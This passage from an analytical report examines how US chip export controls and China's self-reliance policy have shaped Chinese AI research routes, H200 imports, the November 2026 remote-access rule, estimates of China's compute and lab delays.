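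CSET's later study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, examined Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022. It found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, though most of the papers were about routine applications. Nearly all of that period came before the controls.

Zhu's views are even harder to attribute to a chip shortage, because he held them in California. DeRose's *Teaching Computers to See* (2017) quotes him, then a professor at UCLA, as saying that symbolic tasks such as chess were "completely disconnected from reality". According to the Wuhan study, the American military was funding his research in those years. SCMP's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* reported his return in 2020 to lead an institute at Peking University and help set up another with the authorities. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial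 Intelligence* says BIGAI then recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities. A summary of the same study says the institute avoided very large language models "by choice".

The Peking University institute in Wuhan opened only a month after the controls, so they are unlikely to be a reason it was founded. Most of the official support for embodied AI in the table came later, and scarce chips could be one reason for it. ChatGPT, cheaper robots and a weak economy could also be reasons, and the dates don't show which of these mattered.

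Chinese officials were already worried about depending on American technology before the chip controls of October 2022, because of what had happened to ZTE and Huawei. When the Wuhan partners announced their platform in 2021, they called it "autonomously controllable", a common official phrase for technology that foreigners can't take away. These programmes began before the chip controls, so the controls can't have prompted them, but a more general desire for self-reliance could have.

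SpikingBrain grew out of an older interest in brain-inspired AI, but its use of Chinese chips and its low computing needs were responses to the chip shortage. Pan and colleagues say that one of their aims was to train models without Nvidia chips. They used hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX, whose engineers helped to write the paper. They also started from a Qwen model, so they needed less than 2 per cent of the computing power that training from scratch would have taken. The project therefore depended on a language model that Alibaba had already trained in the ordinary way.

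### Why private labs facing the same shortage keep scaling

Private labs are also short of chips, but they continue to build larger language models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-source model. The larger SpikingBrain model has 76 billion. Parameter counts are a crude measure because both models use only some of their parameters at a time, but Kimi K3 is clearly the more ambitious project.

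Tang Jie believes that AGI needs a body and doubts that language models are enough, yet he has built Z.ai's AGI strategy around extending them. His plan, set out in an internal memo in July 2026, has four priorities: longer tasks, teams of AI agents, models that train themselves, and security. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* describes these priorities without mentioning robots.

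One reason may be that Chinese labs avoid risk, as Yao Shunyu complains in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translation from the Tsinghua conference. His example of a safe problem is pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Everyone knows that pretraining works, though it is difficult, but nobody knows whether a new approach to long-term memory will. If a chip shortage adds to this caution, it may actually keep private labs on the established route. Customers also already pay for language models, while a simulated four-year-old brings in no revenue.

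Institutes can take a longer view because public money supports them. The division isn't perfectly neat, since the Institute of Automation helped build both Zidong Taichu and SpikingBrain. The shortage also doesn't affect everyone equally. BAAI is on the US Entity List, while private labs such as Moonshot have been able to rent computing power abroad, so some institutes may have stronger reasons to save chips than the companies do. That could explain some recent projects, but not BIGAI's decision in 2020.

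The chip shortage seems to influence how Chinese researchers build their systems more than which route they choose. It encourages efficient models and work on Chinese hardware at both companies and institutes. The choice of route depends more on what the scientists believe and who funds them. Policy matters a great deal because, without public money, BIGAI and many of the brain institutes would probably be much smaller or not exist. The Party's wish for approved values has had less visible effect, since most Chinese AI still consists of language models. The desire for self-reliance is the part of official ideology with the clearest effect, especially on hardware.

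Scarcity may also have made officials more willing to listen to people like Zhu. In March 2023, five months after the controls, he proposed that China treat AGI like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its Cold War nuclear weapons and space programme, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. In his January 2025 interview with Yuan, he described the idea that other countries could never overcome America's lead in data, computing power and chips as an American "narrative" that damaged their confidence, which is a welcome message for a government that can't buy enough chips.

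But Zhu has not been fashionable in China either. He returned to the World AI Conference in July 2026 after being almost entirely absent since 2019 (晓静, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*). In those years, large models and the belief that enough computing power would produce miracles dominated the main stage. If the chip shortage alone had turned Chinese AI away from language models, Zhu would have had a much bigger audience.

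## What happened when advanced chips were offered and when access was cut

In January 2026 Washington cleared the way for Nvidia to sell the H200, a chip that Chinese labs badly wanted for training, to China. In November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The January offer made Beijing choose between faster progress for its labs and protection for its chipmakers. The November rule affects the labs more directly, but most of its effects are still forecasts because it is so new.

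### The H200 offer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that American officials would refuse these chip exports and introduced case-by-case review, but it set conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers, so that banned organisations couldn't use the chips remotely.

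Beijing changed its position several times in January 2026, according to press reports collected in The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Nvidia reportedly expected Chinese demand for more than two million H200s that year, and Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order over 200,000. In the first full week of January, officials told companies to pause purchases and considered making anyone who bought H200s buy a set proportion of Chinese chips as well. By 13 January they were telling companies to buy only when "necessary", for example for a university laboratory, without defining the word. Customs officers were then told to keep the chips out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*.

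Beijing began making exceptions almost at once. Before the end of January, it allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 H200s, as MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* reports. But China's economic planning agency still had to approve each purchase, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped.

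In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Chinese regulators wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

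On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200 family to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing was clearly the main obstacle to large imports before the halt, but since then it has been harder to tell who is holding up the chips.

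### What Beijing gave up

The H200 calculates at about the same speed as the older H100 but has more memory. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips. Two million H200s would have increased that by more than 40 per cent, although the American volume cap might have allowed fewer. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong alone equal about 13 per cent of China's estimated total.

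Chinese companies clearly wanted advanced chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The largest companies had money to spend on chips but couldn't get the ones they wanted.

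ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. The two companies wanted far more foreign chips than Beijing would let them import, so their priorities evidently differed from the government's.

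### Why Beijing turned most of them away

The simplest explanation is that Beijing cares more about ending dependence on American chips than about giving its labs the best hardware now. The plan to tie H200 purchases to Chinese chips and the guidance officials gave in July both fit this well. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models for users).

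The problem with this explanation is that by late 2026 Chinese chipmakers were already selling nearly everything they could make. The Straits Times reports that SMIC, which manufactures chips for Huawei, was running at 98 per cent of capacity. If customers are already waiting more than a year for Chinese chips, imported H200s don't take many sales from Huawei.

Beijing may have refused the H200s, even during a shortage, to protect Chinese chipmakers' future sales. Programmers who build their systems around CUDA, Nvidia's software, have a good reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, so two million H200s could have left Huawei with few willing customers by the time it could supply them. MERICS notes that smaller companies have been moving to Chinese chips and that uncertainty about imports helps Chinese chipmakers.

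Others saw the January block as a bargaining move. Tom's Hardware suggested that Beijing might be seeking concessions before President Trump's planned visit in April, and some sources had said the same about the H20 in 2025. Bargaining would explain the vague instructions and quick changes, but it is a less convincing explanation for the whole year. When Trump left for Asia in November, he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The earlier meetings hadn't led Beijing to approve imports on a large scale.

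Beijing may instead want AGI but want to reach it on Chinese chips, even if that takes longer. The July guidance offers some support for this, because it reserved scarce foreign chips for training new models at leading companies. A government that cared only about applications would have less reason to do that. But Chinese chips are much better at running models than at training large ones, so any government that wanted competitive Chinese models would have reserved the foreign chips for training.

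A desire for self-reliance best explains why Beijing refused the H200, though bargaining may have affected the timing. The episode is strong evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, but Beijing could still be pursuing AGI more slowly, or it could simply want a strong AI industry that Washington can't cut off.

### DeepSeek's switch to Huawei

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. The model missed its planned May launch. The report relied on unnamed sources and also attributed the delay to slow preparation of training data, so the chips may not explain all of it.

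The report described Beijing as encouraging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, not ordering it to, and the lab could return to Nvidia when those chips failed. DeepSeek also reportedly smuggled large numbers of Nvidia chips, which suggests that it didn't share Beijing's preference for Chinese hardware.

More than a year later, DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes DeepSeek also moving its software from CUDA to CANN, Huawei's open-source alternative. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the state-run Global Times, notes that DeepSeek's V4-Pro can run on several Huawei chips. That is useful, but running a finished model is much easier than training one. The timing and quality of the next flagship will be a better test of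 this effort.

### The November rule

The US Commerce Department published its rule on remote access on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre abroad if they know the data centre will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export rules. That is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s, and the largest training clusters have well over a hundred times as much.

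The rule is written to catch the usual ways around such a limit:

- The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer can't split its order between sites.
- Foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese if their ultimate parent company is in China.
- A foreign company that trains or provides models for a Chinese one is also covered.
- If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier must assume that it is breaking the rule.
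- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will consider each application separately. As of early December, Chinese labs may still have the computing power they were already renting.

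Many suppliers have reacted sooner. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, and a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Legal risk may also make companies cautious, because the Commerce Department now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A data-centre owner who believed the business was legal might well drop a Chinese customer rather than invite questions about the past three years.

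The rule also has some large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could in principle rent chips in Virginia. In *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, ChinaTalk says it expects officials to clarify this. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or videos. That could matter a lot for ByteDance, which ChinaTalk thinks is the main customer of the company that runs two of the biggest data centres in Johor, Malaysia.

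ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that, by the end of 2028, the rule could put China's frontier compute six months behind where it would otherwise be. This assumes that the rule stops somewhat more than half of China's rented computing power. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth stopped adds a little over a month to the delay. Chinese labs may be able to release models with a shorter delay by copying American methods or using their chips better.

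The rule also closes a route that let foreign factories make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to Financial Times reporting that ChinaTalk cites. If those pauses last, the rule will restrict the supply of some Chinese-designed chips as well as access to Nvidia's.

### Where China's compute comes from

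China's compute comes from legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and remote access. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved has a complete count, and estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | China's total, in H100 equivalents | Share from remote access |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| IFP, late 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter |
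| Hutong Research, late 2026 | Not given | About 30% |
| ChinaTalk, 24 November 2026 | About 6 million, implied | About a fifth |

The spring total is from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Such estimates are uncertain. On 17 November the newsletter estimated that Chinese companies got two-fifths of their compute from chips rented abroad, and a week later it cut the estimate to one-fifth because it had changed its model. ChinaTalk also found that remote access supplies about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because the chips abroad are newer and in larger clusters.

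Smuggling is even harder to measure. IFP thinks smuggled chips supply a further fifth of China's total, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI uses two methods, one tracing how chips leave legitimate suppliers and the other looking at how many are on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a supplier and then find a buyer, so the two methods should give similar answers and can be checked against each other. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures in electrical power instead, and puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

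Before the rule, IFP expected the computing power Chinese companies use remotely to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, when China's total would reach 8.8 million. Most of what Chinese companies stand to lose in 2027 is therefore capacity they expected but didn't yet have.

### What losing it could do to research

A simple example shows why losing a quarter of the chips could cut research by much more than a quarter. Suppose Chinese AI companies have 100 units of compute, of which 24 are remote and 20 are smuggled, which is close to IFP's figures. Suppose also that serving users takes 50 units. That share is based loosely on OpenAI's even split in 2025, and Lin Junyang's account of Qwen suggests that Chinese labs may use more for this.

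| Situation | Total | Serving users (assumed) | Left for training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All remote access lost | 76 | 50 | 26 |
| Remote and smuggled chips both lost | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| Remote access lost, Hong Kong's H200s admitted | 89 | 50 | 39 |

Losing remote access cuts total compute by 24 per cent but nearly halves the amount used for training and research, from 50 units to 26. Losing smuggled chips as well leaves 6 units for training and research, a fall of 88 per cent. Training and research take the whole loss because companies try to protect the service that users pay for.

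The result depends heavily on how much compute goes to serving users. If serving took only 30 units, losing both sources would cut research from 70 units to 26, which would be painful but leave a working research programme. Labs could also accept slower service, limit free use or turn away customers, as Moonshot reportedly did in July.

The worst case is also unlikely to happen quickly. Better enforcement would mostly stop new smuggled chips from arriving, and those already in China will keep working for years. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. But a small lab that rents most of its compute abroad could be much worse off than the national average.

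As the last row of the table shows, letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would replace about 13 of the 24 lost units, assuming IFP's total doesn't already include them. Beijing hadn't let them in by early December, perhaps partly because of Nvidia's halt. But if the labs' shortage gets much worse and the chips stay in storage, that will be further evidence that Beijing puts self-reliance first.

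### The separate problem of distillation

Chinese labs were also losing access to American models amid a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The dispute is about developers who secretly collect huge numbers of answers from a rival's model and use them to train their own. Distillation also has many legitimate uses. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI has offered customers tools for it.

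In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. In October it described improved defences. American labs also now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which makes copying harder because the reasoning is often the most useful part to train on.

Accounts conflict on how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Moonshot says Kimi K3's performance came from original design changes. But according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with the company said that American safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Both accounts could be partly true, since a lab can invent a better design and still want to train on answers from a rival's model.

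These defences were in place before the November rule, so some of their effects can be separated from the rule's. The clearest case is Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release. The rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centres another 90 days, so it can hardly have disrupted a training run that should have been nearly finished. In the original Reuters report, a source attributes the missed date partly to safeguards against distillation and mentions the new rule only as a possible cause of further delay. Tom's Hardware instead blames reduced access to chips.

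### Delays so far and delays to come

Most of the alarming statements about the rule are predictions. Companies have some reason to make them, because warning about chips prepares investors for disappointing results and encourages Beijing to help.

| Company | What has already happened | What the company or its sources expect |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Kimi K4 around mid-2027 if all overseas access ends |
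| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date, partly because of distillation defences | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Tencent | Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips | Slower training and later updates for Hunyuan |
| Alibaba | No reported delay to a model | A worse chip shortage over two years; possibly a smaller data-centre expansion |

Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent compute from overseas providers. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. K3 came out in July 2026, so on Moonshot's usual schedule K4 would arrive around January 2027. The forecast implies a delay of about five or six months, but it comes from one unnamed person and can't be tested until January at the earliest.

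After missing its November target, Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. It designed the model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, while the substitute it released, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that's right, the delay matters less than the difference in size suggests, though Z.ai has an interest in presenting its substitute favorably.

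Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease in early November, after American officials had expressed concern but before the rule came out. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, later told analysts that reduced access to compute could delay the next generation of Hunyuan. Alibaba responded by relying more on its own chips, which Eddie Wu said the company was using to train its next Qwen models.

Companies that use AI in their products have noticed much less, because few of them train their own models. AI Plus can therefore continue fairly normally while Moonshot and Z.ai fall behind schedule, at least until the labs have too little compute to serve everyone.

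### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and described a gap of six to seven months, Tom's Hardware reports. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Qian adds that Epoch AI's broader capabilities index has consistently shown Chinese models behind.

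Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47. That 18-point gap is large, but it doesn't translate neatly into a delay in months. Artificial Analysis had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes up facts, and this may explain part of the apparent decline since the summer.

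Fable 5.2 came out after the models in Epoch AI's comparison, so the current gap is probably a little more than seven months. The November rule can't have caused this gap, because labs trained all these models before it took effect. Better American models and defences against distillation are more likely causes.

Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months if the defences hold back Chinese labs further. That forecast assumes that the labs don't find a replacement for the data they have lost. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Global Times that the gap could last for quite some time, a notable statement for a state-run newspaper to print. But he thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

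### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Forecasts for Chinese chips look better when they measure domestic companies' share of China's supply than when they compare output with Nvidia's. The bank UBS thinks that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

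Both forecasts could be right. If American chips disappear from the Chinese market, domestic chips' share of that market will rise towards 100 per cent, however few China makes. Epoch AI's comparison is more useful for judging Chinese AGI labs, because their American rivals will be training on Nvidia's growing output.

IFP's figures are lower still. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Huawei's output would be 1 to 2 per cent of the American total.

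One of the main obstacles to making AI chips in China is high-bandwidth memory, which the chips need to supply data fast enough to keep their processors busy. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, which South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable. The chipmaker SMIC also struggles to buy the best manufacturing equipment. SMIC can make more ordinary chips without solving either problem, so its total output is a poor measure of how many AI chips China can make.

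Huawei is trying to compensate for weaker chips by linking many of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system can rival one of Nvidia's systems on some measures, but it uses hundreds of scarce chips and costs about $8 million, which is too much for many small developers. Huawei has also brought forward the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, but this will help only if it can make enough of the chips.

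Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study by a New York research firm, shows how much depends on production. It compares the AI compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bargains over access | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
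| Washington enforces tight controls | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

These are scenarios, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely. But they make Beijing's preference for domestic chips look fairly sensible. The American lead is three to five times under either US policy if Chinese production grows quickly, but it could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending on US policy, if production grows slowly.

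That is a good argument for building a domestic chip industry, but a weaker one for leaving 600,000 H200s in a warehouse. Importing them would help the labs immediately, and it would hurt Huawei only if they replaced chips that Huawei could actually deliver. A scholar who advises the government on AI policy told The Straits Times that the American restrictions gave China a "window period" to develop. From that point of view, a shortage is somewhat useful because it forces companies to make Chinese chips work, even though it holds back the labs in the meantime.

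### Whether any lab gave up on AGI

None of the labs is reported to have dropped AGI as a goal because of the new restrictions, but their schedules and hardware plans have changed. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe, Z.ai still intends to release GLM-5.5, and DeepSeek is training on Huawei's chips. These steps make sense for a lab that still wants to build frontier models.

This is only modest evidence that their goals are secure. The rule had been in force for little more than two weeks by early December, and a lab losing confidence in AGI would have good reasons not to tell its investors. Still, if the goal had depended mainly on easy access to American chips, the tightening since 2022 should already have weakened it. During that time, DeepSeek and Moonshot started, and the founders spoke more openly about AGI.

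The greater danger for the young labs is running out of money, since they depend on new models to raise funds and may not survive a long delay. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects that Moonshot and MiniMax will have to rent computing power from larger Chinese rivals, which have more chips and are building competing models. A founder might still believe in AGI but lose the means to pursue it independently.
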